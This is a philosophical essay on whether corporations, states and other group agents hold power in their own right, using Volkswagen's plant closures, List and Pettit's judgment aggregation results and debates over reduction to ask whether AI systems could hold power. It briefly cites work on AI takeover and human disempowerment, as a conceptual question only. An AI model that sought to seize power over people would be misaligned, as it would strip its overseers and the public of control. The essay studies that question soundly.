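# Corporations, states and other group agents as precedents for AI systems that hold power

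## What it means for something to hold power

People speak of corporations, states and government bureaucracies as holding power over workers, citizens and one another. Philosophers disagree about whether this is literally true or only shorthand for the power of the people inside them. If an organization can hold power without being a human being, then perhaps an artificial intelligence (AI) system can too. How good a precedent organizations are for AI depends first on what it means to hold power.

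The last car left the assembly line at Volkswagen's Dresden factory on 16 December 2025. It was the first time in the company's 88-year history that it had completely shut down production at a German site, according to the Oman Observer's *VW stops production at German site for first time* (2025). The shutdown carried out an agreement that management and employee representatives had reached a year earlier. The terms listed by Volkswagen Group included the end of car production in Dresden, a cut of more than 35,000 jobs across the German sites, and job security for the workforce until the end of 2030.

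The company's governance makes it unlikely that one person could have ordered this alone. Steitz and Waldersee's *Explainer-Volkswagen Law* describes a supervisory board of twenty, half of them labour representatives, and a 1960 statute that requires two-thirds of the board to approve any decision to build or move a plant. The clause does not mention closures, but Steitz and Waldersee conclude that the labour members can veto any far-reaching plan that affects the factories. The largest shareholder, the Porsche and Piëch families' holding company, could not have forced the decision either. It has 53.3% of the votes, but the most important shareholder resolutions need more than 80%, and the state of Lower Saxony has 20%, enough to block them.

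In July 2026 the chief executive, Oliver Blume, brought the board a restructuring plan that put four more German plants at risk. The board voted it down by 12 to 7, company sources told More and Amann in *Volkswagen rescue plan blocked by powerful labour faction, sources say*. In September the board unanimously approved a plan but ordered no closures. Volkswagen Group announced that it could not currently secure production for the four plants from dates staggered between 2031 and 2034, and that it was assessing other uses for them.

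It is natural to say that Volkswagen ended car production in Dresden. The dispute is over whether that statement is true as it stands or is shorthand for a longer one about Blume, the works council and the families.

### Power-to and power-over

Modern political thought uses two ideas of power, and *The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh, 2023) traces both to Thomas Hobbes. Power-to is the capacity to bring about outcomes, or in the words of Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), the means "to obtain some future apparent Good". Power-over is the capacity to affect what other agents do or can do. Its best-known modern version is the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 definition, under which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. The definition used here is a little wider than Dahl's, since one agent can narrow another's options without getting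 the other to do anything in particular. Volkswagen had the power to end car production in Dresden. It also had power over the people who worked there, because it could narrow their choices to options such as a transfer or a termination agreement.

The two can come apart. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a cure for cancer. The researcher grows rich and can do more than before, but so can the patients, and nobody has lost anything. Theorists disagree about how the two ideas fit together. Some treat power-over as one kind of power-to, namely the capacity to impose one's will on others, while others think the word "power" simply has two different meanings. Abizadeh holds that social power is at bottom a relation between an agent and an outcome. In his diagnosis, people equate it with power-over because they assume, with the sociologist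 Max Weber, that power must be able to overcome resistance. His own formula has room for help as well:

*Within a structural context c, an agent v has social power in so far as v can effect outcomes O, with the assistance of agents X, despite the resistance of agents Y.*

Either X or Y may be empty. In the Dresden case, v is Volkswagen (if Volkswagen is an agent at all), O is the end of car production, X includes the managers and employee representatives who signed the agreement, and Y is whoever would have preferred to keep the line running. Kolodny (2023) criticises the formula in *Partners and Patients* and offers a revised version. The original formula is still useful for laying out a claim about power, because anyone who uses it has to say who is helping.

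Having power also differs from exercising it. The sociologist Steven Lukes calls power "a potentiality, not an actuality" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power*, 2005). In June 2026, for example, Volkswagen's labour representatives could block a restructuring, though the board had not yet voted on one. They used that power in July, and in September they still had it but let the plan through. By contrast, Hannah Arendt wrote that power vanishes the moment people disperse, and Iris Marion Young, following Michel Foucault, held that it exists only in action. The disagreement matters for AI because, on Lukes's view, a system that could control people but never did would still have power over them. Bales defines power-over in the same way.

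### Holders, tools, causes and structures

Hayward and Lukes's *Nobody to Shoot?*, a written dialogue between a political scientist and a sociologist, closes with a scene from John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*. A tenant farmer threatens to shoot a man who has come on a tractor to knock down his house. The driver replies that another man would soon be on the tractor, that he has his orders from the bank, and that the bank gets its orders from the East. He says that perhaps there is nobody to shoot.

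A power holder is the entity to which a power belongs. By Lukes's test, agents hold power only when they can act or not act and acting otherwise would make a difference to the outcome. A tractor that knocks down a house fails the first condition. It is a tool, and the power it adds belongs to whoever directs it. The driver meets the first condition, since he could climb down, but he fails the second, because the house would be knocked down anyway. Bales draws a corresponding distinction for AI, between people using AI systems as tools to seize power for themselves and AI systems seizing power and becoming the holders.

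Power-to in the political sense needs an agent as its holder. Read literally, "the capacity to bring about outcomes" would also cover a storm, which no one directs. Hurricane Katrina wrecked much of the housing in New Orleans in 2005, and two years later the shortage had nearly doubled the cost of rental units. When Lukes asks where power lay, he looks not at the hurricane but at the federal emergency agency, which was closing its trailer camps; the city housing authority, which had approved the demolition of 4,000 damaged public units; and the Pentagon officials who hesitated to send troops into an American city without the state governor's consent. The hurricane was only a cause because, unlike these agencies and officials, it could not have done otherwise.

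The boundary between a holder of power and a structure is contested. A structure is a standing arrangement of rules, roles, incentives and expectations within which agents act, and the usual example is a market. In older American cities, the housing market has long worked against people who are poor or black. This is partly because landlords discriminate and officials use zoning to keep out apartment buildings, and Lukes calls those people powerful. It is also partly because many people decided to move to the suburbs, without anyone coordinating them. Lukes calls that part structural and does not describe it as power.

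Hayward objects, using the example of the federal mortgage programme that began in the 1930s. Up to the early 1960s, it gave less than two percent of its insured loans to African-Americans, and it insured white buyers on condition that they bought in segregated neighbourhoods. No agency does this now, but the pattern persists because the programme created homeowners with property values to protect. People made the pattern and could change it, so Hayward thinks that students of power should study it as power, whether or not anyone is to blame. Lukes answers that one can fight a structure without calling it powerful, and that too much talk of "the system" excuses officials. Both have a point, but Hayward's usage allows for power without a holder, and the inference from organizations to AI systems is about holders. Lukes's usage therefore suits it better, though a machine that holds no power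 may still be part of a structure that constrains people.

Volkswagen's case shows how hard the boundary is to place. The head of the Volkswagen brand called the Dresden decision "absolutely necessary from an economic perspective", which comes close to saying that the company had no choice. But in 2026 the board refused one plan in July and approved another in September, under the same Chinese competition and American tariffs, which suggests that the market left it room to choose. Lukes admits that judgments of this kind are contentious and not simply matters of fact.

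### Why people attribute power at all

Peter Morriss, a philosopher of power, asked what people need the concept for, and Lukes reports his answer that it serves practical, moral and evaluative purposes. The practical purpose is to learn what we and others can do, so that we can get what we want or avoid harm. In an example Lukes borrows, the CIA needs to know whom to bribe. Someone who hoped to save the Zwickau plant in the summer of 2026 would have wasted effort by lobbying Blume alone. Investors, who have money at stake, also want to know what Volkswagen itself can do. *‘Much better than feared outcome’* (McHugh 2026) quotes Deutsche Bank's analysts, who wrote after the September vote that it had eased a worry over "whether the company is still capable of making the difficult decisions".

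In moral matters, people ask who has power in order to decide whom to hold responsible. Lukes includes praise as well as blame, and he distinguishes both from political responsibility, which officials can bear because of their office, even for problems they did nothing to cause. People also make moral judgments about organizations. *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers* describes the view of some philosophers that British Petroleum was to blame for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and that this does not determine whether any particular employee was guilty. In Dresden, a union official accused the company of breaking a promise, saying that the deal had included a plan for the site with guaranteed employment and that the plan never came.

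The evaluative purpose is to judge whole societies by how far they leave citizens free from the power of others and how far they let them meet their own needs. A critic of the Volkswagen statute might complain that it lets one German state and a labour bloc obstruct a company with about 650,000 employees. A defender might reply that without it those employees would be at the mercy of two families. They can have this argument without blaming anybody, but they first need to know who holds power.

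The three purposes can require different senses of holding power. A supplier who wants to predict Volkswagen's next move may treat it as a single agent without caring whether it really is one, but someone who blames the company needs its agency to be more than a convenient fiction. An organization or an AI system may therefore hold power in a sense that is adequate for predicting what it will do but not for blaming it.

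### The argument from precedent and its rival

With these terms in place, the inference from organizations to machines takes this form:

1. Some organizations hold power in their own right.
2. They do so through features that require neither humanity nor consciousness.
3. Some AI systems have those features.

Therefore, some AI systems can hold power.

Ordinary practice favours the first premise. Companies decide on prices, working conditions and where to locate, and *Political theories of the business corporation* credits them with immense economic, political and cultural power. But this practice does not prove the premise. Eliminativists about group agency regard a company's beliefs and goals as a useful fiction. *Groups as fictional agents* proposes, on grounds of parsimony, that there is no reason to attribute a mind to a group if the minds of individuals are enough to explain what it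 does.

The argument depends on the second premise more than it seems to. The conclusion follows only if the features are sufficient for holding power, not just features that powerful organizations happen to have. The usual candidate is a decision procedure through which a group forms goals and pursues them rationally, and Christian List and Philip Pettit proposed conditions for agency that specify what this involves. But if such a procedure yields power only when human beings staff it, an AI system could have the same procedure and hold no power.

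The rival argument starts there, and it uses the same precedents:

1. An organization's power always runs through people, who decide, obey and carry out.
2. So the precedents show only that people can hold power by means of organizations, or that organizations can hold it by means of people.
3. An AI system does not consist of people.

Therefore, the precedents give no support to the claim that machines can hold power.

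Foucault expressed this side's view when he wrote that to speak of structures or mechanisms of power is to suppose "that certain persons exercise power over others". The "or" in the second step covers two positions. The stronger is that Volkswagen's power consists only of the powers of its managers, owners and workers, which contradicts premise 1 of the argument from precedent. The milder grants that the power is Volkswagen's own but holds that it could not exist without willing people in the X slot of Abizadeh's formula, which challenges premise 2. Neither position shows that AI systems cannot hold power, since they might hold it on grounds that have nothing to do with organizations.

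The evidence for premise 1 includes states and bureaucracies as well as business firms. If the claim that corporations already are artificial intelligences is true, premise 3 would need almost no further argument.

| Concept | Meaning | Where it bears |
|---|---|---|
| Group agent | An organized collective that forms beliefs and goals of its own and acts on them | Premise 1; its defining features are the candidates for premise 2 |
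| Supervenience | A group's attitudes supervene on its members' attitudes if the first cannot change without some change in the second | Premise 1 |
| Reduction | The claim that one can fully restate facts about an organization's power as facts about individuals' powers | Premise 1, which the stronger rival denies |
| Structural power | Power an agent has through its position in a social or economic structure | Premise 1 |
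| Elicitory power | Abizadeh's term for power by which an agent obtains welcome outcomes without acting intentionally to get them | Premise 2, since it may shorten the list of features |
| Legal person | An entity that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name | Premises 1 and 2 |
| Domination | In republican political theory, being subject to another's unchecked capacity to interfere, whether or not the other uses it | The conclusion: what it would mean for the people affected |
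| Responsibility gap | A harm that an agent causes and for which the responsibility one can assign to people falls short | The conclusion: whom to hold to account |

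## Group agents and the conditions for being one

If only agents can hold power, Volkswagen holds power in its own right only if Volkswagen is itself an agent. The same test applies to an AI system, so it helps to have a definition of agency that does not mention human beings. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives one that builds on his earlier work with Pettit. An intentional agent is an entity in some environment that meets at least three conditions:

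- Some of its states represent the world as being a certain way. These representational states are its beliefs.
- Others are motivational: they specify what it wants the world to be like. These are its desires or goals.
- It can act on its surroundings, and its beliefs guide how it pursues its goals.

List's example is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it. The belief and the desire together explain the walk to the kitchen and make it reasonable. The three conditions don't require emotions, consciousness or a brain, and List thinks animals, robots and organized collectives can all meet them. A moral agent must also be able to reason about what it ought to do.

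Volkswagen seems to qualify as a group agent. Its announcement that it could not currently secure production for four German plants reads like a statement of belief. It wants to sell cars at a profit, and it can close an assembly line or keep it running. But each of these descriptions could be a figure of speech. In List's example, people who say that Microsoft intends to increase its profits may only mean that its managers, directors or shareholders do.

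### The case for realism

Realists about group agency hold that some groups literally are agents. List supports this view with an indispensability argument:

1. To make sense of what certain organized collectives do, one has to ascribe intentional agency to them.
2. If one has to ascribe a property to something in order to explain its behaviour, one has a provisional justification for assuming that it really has the property.

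Therefore, one has a provisional justification for assuming that these collectives really are intentional agents.

The evidence for the first step comes from social science. Economists model a firm as a single decision-maker that maximizes profit, and scholars of international relations have modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. List remarks that a profit-maximizing firm may fit the economists' picture of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human does. These examples show that treating groups as agents is useful, but they do not yet show that social scientists need to do so, and most objections to realism begin with this point.

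The second step applies the naturalistic ontological attitude, a principle from the philosophy of science. It holds that we find out what exists in a domain by looking at what the best scientific theories of it cannot do without. Physicists need gravity and electromagnetic fields to explain certain phenomena, which is a good reason to think both are real. The justification is provisional because theories change and there may be special reasons to doubt a particular one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* similarly treats explanatory power as only prima facie evidence that talk of group attitudes is not simply false, since false theories sometimes explain a good deal.

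The argument does not count every group of people as an agent. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are not one, because giving them a collective goal would not help anyone understand their movements. Workers on strike are a harder case, because they coordinate, may share an intention, and can together shut a factory that none of them could shut alone. List still locates the agency in the individual workers, because joint action is not enough for group agency. The union that called the strike may be a group agent, since it has officers, rules and a way of reaching decisions that outlasts any one dispute. A firm has these things too, and economists explain its conduct by its goals. It can be an agent even when its members disagree about what it should do. A 12 to 7 split on Volkswagen's supervisory board is no evidence against the company's agency, so long as one needs to treat the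 company as an agent to explain what it does overall.

### Being an agent and being interpretable as one

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test that many theorists of group agency have adopted. One takes the "intentional stance" towards a thing by assuming that it is rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act to serve those wants. His favourite example is a chess-playing computer. Predicting its next move from its circuits would be enormously laborious, but a decent player can often predict it by assuming that the computer knows the rules and wants to win. Dennett calls anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way an intentional system. A volcano is not an intentional system, because we can predict its behaviour better from physical laws.

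In *Collective intentionality and the social sciences* (2002), Deborah Tollefsen argued that certain groups are literally intentional agents. Her position, interpretivism, is that something is an intentional agent if and only if others can interpret it as one. In *Interpreting Organizations*, she adds that an agent needs a rational point of view, from which it deliberates and which is a locus of authority and responsibility. She argues that organizations have one. A review of her book *Groups as Agents* quotes her as writing that interpreting groups "is just an extension of our practice of making sense of individuals".

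List's own view is more demanding. He treats successful interpretation as good evidence that something meets the three conditions, whereas for an interpretivist, being an agent is nothing more than being successfully interpretable as one. A shell company that buys and sells whatever its owner tells it to would pass a simple interpretivist test, because an outsider could predict its dealings quite well by assuming that it has goals. On List's view, one would still have to ask whether the company has any goals of its own or only its owner's. Similarly, a chatbot that people can predict by treating it as an agent passes Dennett's test, but on List's account there may be nothing inside it that amounts to a belief or a goal.

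Other philosophers also think that a group's internal workings matter. *Explaining collective agency* defends a form of interpretivism in which an interpreter cannot treat an organization as a black box. Strohmaier (2019), in *Two theories of group agency*, prefers functionalism, which defines mental states by the role they play within a system. He considers distinct groups that always have exactly the same members, as two committees of one club might, and whose members know what each group has decided. He argues that functionalists can accommodate such cases but interpretivists cannot.

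### The discursive dilemma

If a group's view on every question were simply the view of most of its members, there would be little need to ascribe beliefs to the group as well. The strongest reason for thinking that things are more complicated is a voting puzzle, which the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified in the 1980s in courts with several judges. Suppose that three people vote on two propositions, p and q, and on their conjunction:

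| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | yes | yes | yes |
| Member B | yes | no | no |
| Member C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A group that decides by majority vote can accept p, accept q and reject "p and q", even when each member is consistent. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give the example of a three-judge court that must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant breached it (q). One judge accepts both, one accepts only p, and one accepts only q. If the judges vote only on liability (the conclusion-based procedure), the defendant wins by two votes to one. If they vote on each issue and derive the verdict from the results (the premise-based procedure), the defendant loses.

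List and Pettit give another example, with three premises, in which the result is stranger. The workers in an employee-owned company must decide whether to forgo a pay rise to pay for a safety measure, such as a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worth making only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
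|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Employee 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Employee 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each employee rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise has a two-to-one majority, so under the premise-based procedure the company gives up the pay rise.

A group cannot escape the difficulty by deciding one question at a time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that announces tax cuts in January and higher defence spending in June, each after a majority vote. In September it has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. Its earlier announcements point towards cuts, but a majority of its members may oppose them. The party can follow its members on each question and risk contradicting itself, or keep its positions consistent and sometimes overrule its members. Pettit calls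 this choice the discursive dilemma.

### The impossibility theorem

One might hope that a cleverer voting rule would solve the problem. List and Pettit proved that no rule of a certain broad kind can. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people whose agenda includes at least p, q, "p and q" and the negation of "p and q". It assumes that each member's judgments are complete (for every proposition on the agenda, the member accepts either it or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the member accepts whatever on the agenda follows from the rest). The group's judgments should be complete, consistent and deductively closed as well. The rule that produces them should also meet three conditions:

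- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of views, provided that each member's views are rational in the sense just described.
- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference who holds which views. If two members swapped all their judgments, the result would stay the same.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

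No rule satisfies all of these demands together, as the three-member case shows. Anonymity and systematicity jointly imply that the group must treat two propositions alike if equally many members accept them. In the first table, p and q have two supporters each, and so does the negation of "p and q", which B and C accept. The group must therefore accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", because it has rejected the negation. Deductive closure then requires it to accept p, which it has rejected.

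The same reasoning works for larger groups if members are added in pairs, one who accepts both p and q and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to p, one to q and one to the negation of their conjunction, so the three propositions remain equally supported. This covers every odd number of members from three upwards, and a group with an even number can consist entirely of such pairs.

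In practice, groups reach consistent judgments by giving up one of the conditions. If members can be ordered along a single spectrum so that, on every proposition, those in favour are on one side and those against are on the other, majority voting in a group with an odd number of members gives consistent results, which are always the judgments of the member in the middle. Relying on this abandons universal domain, since nothing guarantees that members' views will line up. A group can abandon anonymity by letting one person decide, or by authorizing its directors to settle conflicts, and List and Pettit think that many corporate bodies implicitly do this. The premise-based procedure abandons systematicity, because it puts some propositions to a vote and derives the others. Members then have to agree on which propositions are the premises, and they often disagree.

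A group can also give up completeness and accept only what a large majority supports. With three propositions, counting each together with its negation, a threshold of more than two thirds prevents contradictions. In a group of three that means unanimity, which would leave the group in the first table with no collective view on anything. List and Pettit say that a group which had to wait for such agreement would usually be in "suspended animation". Dietrich and List (2009), in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, later worked out which agendas allow a group to decide proposition by proposition while meeting further demands, such as that no individual has a veto.

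### What the theorem proves about groups

Realists about group agency accept that a group's attitudes supervene on its members' attitudes, so the group cannot change its mind unless something changes in theirs. They do not believe in a collective spirit that exists independently of the members. Even so, the theorem implies that one cannot always find out what a group thinks about a question by finding out what its members think about it.

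In the employees' case, all three oppose sacrificing the pay rise, but the company gives it up under the premise-based procedure. If all three came to believe that the danger is not serious, they would still oppose the sacrifice, but the company would now oppose it too. The company's judgment on the sacrifice would change because the employees had changed their judgments on a different proposition. In *Group Agency and Supervenience*, List and Pettit therefore say that supervenience must be "setwise" rather than "proposition-wise", meaning that the group's view on one matter depends on its members' whole sets of judgments across many.

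A group's attitudes also depend on its decision procedure, since the same votes can produce opposite verdicts under the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures. The group's attitudes supervene on its members' attitudes only if the procedure stays fixed or the members' attitudes include their acceptance of it.

The theorem shows less than some uses of it suggest. It rules out the simple translation on which "the company believes that the danger is serious" always means that most of its members believe so, but not a longer translation that mentions all their judgments and the rules they follow. It also does not show that every organization has a mind of its own. If one person's judgments automatically become the group's, the group's attitudes are just that person's. Volkswagen, where owners, labour representatives and a state government must make decisions together, is a better candidate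 for group agency than a firm whose founder decides everything.

AI systems do not need a theorem of this kind. List acknowledges that he has no comparable result for them, but he points out that the worry about reduction arises for groups because their attitudes supervene on their members'. An AI system's attitudes, if it has any, do not supervene on those of its designers or operators, who cause the system to be as it is much as parents influence an adult child. If an AI system is an agent at all, the case for treating it as a separate one is stronger on this point than the case for a company.

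### Useful fictions and strategic votes

Lars Moen, who defends the fictionalist view in *Groups as fictional agents*, accepts that majority judgments can be inconsistent but denies that a group mind is needed to explain what happens next. People can have good reasons to talk as if a group were an agent. Such talk saves time, can give a collective decision legitimacy, and can help with prediction, as when international relations theorists treat a country as a single player.

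Moen's argument from parsimony requires that individuals' beliefs and aims explain whatever the group does. He thinks they can, because individuals have ways of controlling the outcome, such as setting the agenda. If the chair of the employees' meeting puts only the pay sacrifice to a vote, it loses by three votes to none. If the chair instead puts the three premises to a vote and lets the decision follow from them, the pay sacrifice passes. Someone who knows what the chair wants can explain either result without mentioning what the company believes.

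Members who don't control the agenda can still vote strategically. In the first table, B accepts p but rejects the conjunction. The group is about to accept the conjunction under the premise-based procedure, but B can prevent this by also voting against p, leaving it with only one supporter. If B votes sincerely and the conjunction passes, Moen infers that B cared more about getting p accepted than about defeating the conjunction. A result by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite implies that with three or more possible outcomes, practically any procedure short of dictatorship is open to such manipulation. Franz Dietrich and List extended the result to judgments on connected propositions.

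"Control" is a strong word here, because B can steer the vote only by guessing correctly how A and C will vote. If all three guess wrongly, they may produce a result that none of them wanted. Their beliefs, aims and mistakes would still explain that result, which is all that Moen's argument from parsimony requires.

Strategic voting can also lead a group to false judgments. Moen, in *Redundant Group Agency*, draws on List and Pettit's standards for a rational agent, whose attitudes should fit its actions, one another and the facts. The premise-based procedure keeps a group's judgments consistent with one another, but it can give members a reason to misreport what they know. Suppose that all three employees can see that the danger is serious, but two of them vote that it is not because they do not want to lose the pay rise. The company then officially believes something that everyone in it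 knows to be false. An observer who took the intentional stance would have expected the company to recognise the danger, and would have to look at the individual employees to understand why it does not.

Realists can point out that people believe false things too. Moen agrees but replies that we can usually understand a person's mistake, for instance because the evidence was hard to get, whereas here the evidence was easy to see. That reply is not quite enough, because people also deny obvious facts when the facts are inconvenient. Someone who thought of the company as reluctant to spend money might have predicted its denial.

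List and Pettit's more general answer is that one can understand an organization without tracking its members, just as one can understand a person without tracking individual neurons. The person's behaviour follows a stable pattern even as the neurons vary. Moen objects that members, unlike neurons, have aims of their own and can vote strategically. He is right about the difference, but its importance depends on how often members' manoeuvring disrupts the organization's pattern of behaviour. He concludes that treating a group as an agent reliably predicts its behaviour only under ideal circumstances. That is a claim about how real organizations behave, so invented examples with three voters cannot establish it.

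If Moen is right, the argument from precedent loses its first premise, at least where it relies on organizations being agents. But his objection would not show that AI systems cannot be agents, because he says it depends on the view that groups consist of several agents and individuals do not. A single AI system has no members with private aims, and the chess computer is a standard case where the intentional stance works. The objection would still apply to a team of AI agents with different goals.

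### Shared plans and roles

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig also explains group action through individuals, but he starts from cooperation rather than voting. Suppose that two people paint a house together. According to a review of his work in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, each of them has a "we-intention", which is an ordinary intention in one person's mind. It differs from other intentions in its content, because each person intends that the two of them paint the house by way of a shared plan. On this account, the pair is not a third agent in addition to the two people.

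A company is harder to explain in this way, because most of Volkswagen's employees never shared a plan about Dresden. In *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017), Ludwig addresses this with the idea of a status role. A role such as director or cashier exists because people collectively accept that whoever holds it has a certain function, which the holder carries out partly by acting intentionally in the role. On this type of account, it is enough that assembly workers accept the board's authority to decide, even if they have no view about the future of the plant.

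This approach can also account for the employees who give up a pay rise against their own judgment. None thinks the sacrifice worthwhile, but each accepts the procedure and is willing to abide by its result. This explanation restates the company's decision in terms of individuals' attitudes, though to the procedure rather than to the sacrifice. The impossibility theorem does not rule that out.

Realists can accept all of this. List says that organized collectives often rely on joint action, and that shared intentions can help people form a group agent. The remaining disagreement is about whether the company's own beliefs and goals explain anything further once one knows all the roles and plans. They plainly do for a supplier or a regulator who does not know the roles and plans. Attributing beliefs and goals to the company is therefore useful, which Ludwig and Moen could both accept. But the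 realist needs the stronger claim that even a complete account of the individuals would leave something out, and the voting paradoxes alone do not establish it. Whether an organization's power reduces to its members' powers is a separate question, since two groups with the same attitudes may be able to do very different things.

### Whether a voting rule is enough

List and Pettit see a group mind reflecting on its own attitudes when a group corrects its majority's inconsistent judgments. But it is hard to see where the premise-based procedure involves any reflection. Someone could run the procedure on a spreadsheet, which would turn the employees' answers into a consistent set of judgments, but it would have no desires and would do nothing about the danger. The spreadsheet would meet at most part of the first of List's three conditions. Pettit accepts that talk of what the electorate wants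 is sometimes only a metaphor, even though electorates have voting rules.

In Pettit's preferred model, members vote, notice when the group's judgments are inconsistent overall, and discuss which one the group should give up. Tollefsen describes them as adopting the organization's rational point of view in place of their own. This looks much more like reflection, but Moen replies that the reflection happens in the members' heads. It is also unclear how such a group gets started, because a collective that adopts a procedure to make itself rational already seems to be acting as an agent. A realist can avoid this circularity by saying that the founders act as individuals when they set up the procedure, and that the group becomes an agent only once the procedure is working.

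To meet all three conditions, a group also needs goals that persist from one vote to the next and some means of acting on them. The vote on the electrocution guard settles what the company thinks it should do, but the company does it only if somebody in the payroll office withholds the pay rise and somebody else installs the guard.

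## Whether an organization's power is only its members' power

The company needs a payroll clerk and an electrician to carry out its vote, so someone might conclude that its power is really the power of these two and the employees who voted. This conclusion can mean several things, and each needs its own argument.

The weakest claim, dependence, is that a company can do nothing unless people act for it. Hardly anyone denies this. A stronger claim, about explanation, is that one can explain everything a company can do by describing the people involved, what they want and how they deal with one another. The strongest claim, reduction, is that a complete list of what individuals can do would already include the company's power, leaving none to attribute to the company itself.

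An organization's power can depend on its members without being only their power. A general's power depends on soldiers, but nobody infers that it belongs to them. Explaining an organization's power by its members' actions also does not show that the power is only theirs. The actions of inventors, lawyers and officials can fully explain how a company obtained a patent, but that explanation does not show that any of them owns the patent. Only the claim that an organization's power is nothing more than its members' power contradicts the first premise of the argument from precedent, that some organizations hold power in their own right.

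### Individualists, holists and corporate actors

Methodological individualists explain political events in terms of individuals and their interactions. The philosopher Jeroen Van Bouwel identifies three periods of especially intense debate about this doctrine: around 1900, the 1950s, and the 1980s and 1990s. Methodological holists oppose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* uses "holism" for two theses: that social scientists cannot do without explanations in terms of social wholes, and that these explanations do not always need an account of the individuals who make up those wholes. Both sides are arguing about explanation, so someone can be an individualist in this sense and still deny that social wholes reduce to individuals.

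In *Rational Choice and Political Power*, the political scientist Keith Dowding analyses power as a bargaining game and assesses each actor's power by their resources. For Volkswagen's dispute of July 2026, one would list each side's board seats and shareholder votes. This list largely explains why nobody could impose a plan, and it does not include Volkswagen itself as an actor.

The list is harder to write when the company bargains with a supplier, because the relevant resources are factories, cash and a brand, which legally belong to the company. A reductionist has to attribute them to whoever can direct their use.

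Resources also do not turn into power by themselves. A thousand tenants may have enough money between them to take their landlord to court, but they face a collective action problem because each would rather the others paid. In *Rational choice and community power structures*, Dowding, Dunleavy and colleagues argue that both the pluralists, who think many groups share power in a community, and their radical critics went wrong by ignoring such problems. If this is right, an organized group can do more than an unorganized one with the same people and money. An individualist can accept that and attribute the difference to what the members expect of one another.

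The sociologist James Coleman also started from individuals, but he concluded that organizations gain power that individuals lose. He built on the work of Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, who showed that modern organizations split ownership into two kinds of rights. Benefit rights entitle their holder to the gains from a resource, and usage rights entitle their holder to control it. A Volkswagen shareholder can collect a dividend but cannot tell the factory what to build. In Coleman's account, people who invest in a corporate body or join one hand over usage rights, and so lose power in exchange for the benefits. He devised methods to calculate this loss. In *The Asymmetric Society*, he calls the bodies that receive these rights corporate actors and includes governments and trade unions among them. The transfer can be reversed, and in *Foundations of Social Theory* Coleman examines how people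 revoke authority through revolts and revolutions.

A reductionist will ask who received the power that the shareholders gave up. If the managers did, power has only moved from some people to others, and "corporate actor" is a name for the managers. That may well describe a firm that one family runs. At Volkswagen, however, no single person or bloc could impose a plan, but the board as a whole could adopt one. Coleman would assign that control to the corporate actor, and a reductionist would assign it to the board members jointly. The shareholders' transfer of rights is compatible with both views.

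List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, try to reconcile individualism and holism. They accept the individualist claim that political phenomena result from individuals' attitudes and behaviour. But they argue that a description of the individuals leaves out properties that matter for the explanation when a social regularity is robust to changes in the individuals who produce it. Their examples come from ethnic conflict, social networks and international relations.

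Volkswagen is another example. Ten labour representatives who vote together can stop the board from building or moving a plant, whoever they are and whatever their reasons. A historian who explained a blocked plant through the life stories of the ten representatives at the time might get every detail right and still miss that another ten would have blocked it too. If the outcome had depended on one unusually persuasive member, that member's life story would have been the better explanation.

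This settles more about explanation than about reduction. A reductionist can agree that social scientists need to talk about the labour bloc and still hold that the bloc's power consists of ten people's votes. List's indispensability argument is meant to show that the first claim counts against the second.

### A board of five

A small example makes it possible to calculate how a body's power compares with its members'. Suppose that a board has five members, nobody abstains, and three votes carry a proposal. A member is decisive if changing that one vote would change the result. The other four can vote in 2⁴ = 16 ways:

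| Yes votes among the other four | Number of combinations | Result if the fifth votes yes | Result if the fifth votes no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Fails | Fails |
| 1 | 4 | Fails | Fails |
| 2 | 6 | Passes | Fails |
| 3 | 4 | Passes | Passes |
| 4 | 1 | Passes | Passes |

The fifth member's vote changes the outcome only when the other four split two against two, which happens in 6 of the 16 combinations. If each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the rest, the fifth member has a 0.375 chance of being decisive. The board reaches a decision in all 16 combinations.

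The members' figures also aren't shares of the board's power, since five times 0.375 is 1.875 rather than 1. When all five votes vary, there are 32 combinations, and in 12 of them (two unanimous votes and ten splits of four to one) the board makes a decision that no single member could have changed. The board's power to settle a question is therefore neither a power that any member has nor the sum of the members' chances of being decisive.

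The members still had some power in those 12 cases, because being decisive is only one way to have power. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, imagines three small assassins who push a car over a cliff with their victim in the trunk. Any two of them could have done it, but none could have done it alone. Each assassin still plainly helped to kill the victim. Abizadeh explains that each push was a necessary element of some set of actions that was sufficient for the killing. The same holds for a board that votes five to nil. Any three of the votes would have been enough to pass the proposal, which makes ten possible trios, and each member's vote belongs to six of them. Each member is therefore a partial cause of the decision and has some degree of power together with the others.

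A reductionist can therefore reply that the voting rule and the members' votes fully determine the board's decision. On this view, "the board can pass the proposal" means that any of the ten trios of members can pass it, and the board has no further power. The arithmetic cannot refute this view, because it also derives the board's decision from the rule and the votes.

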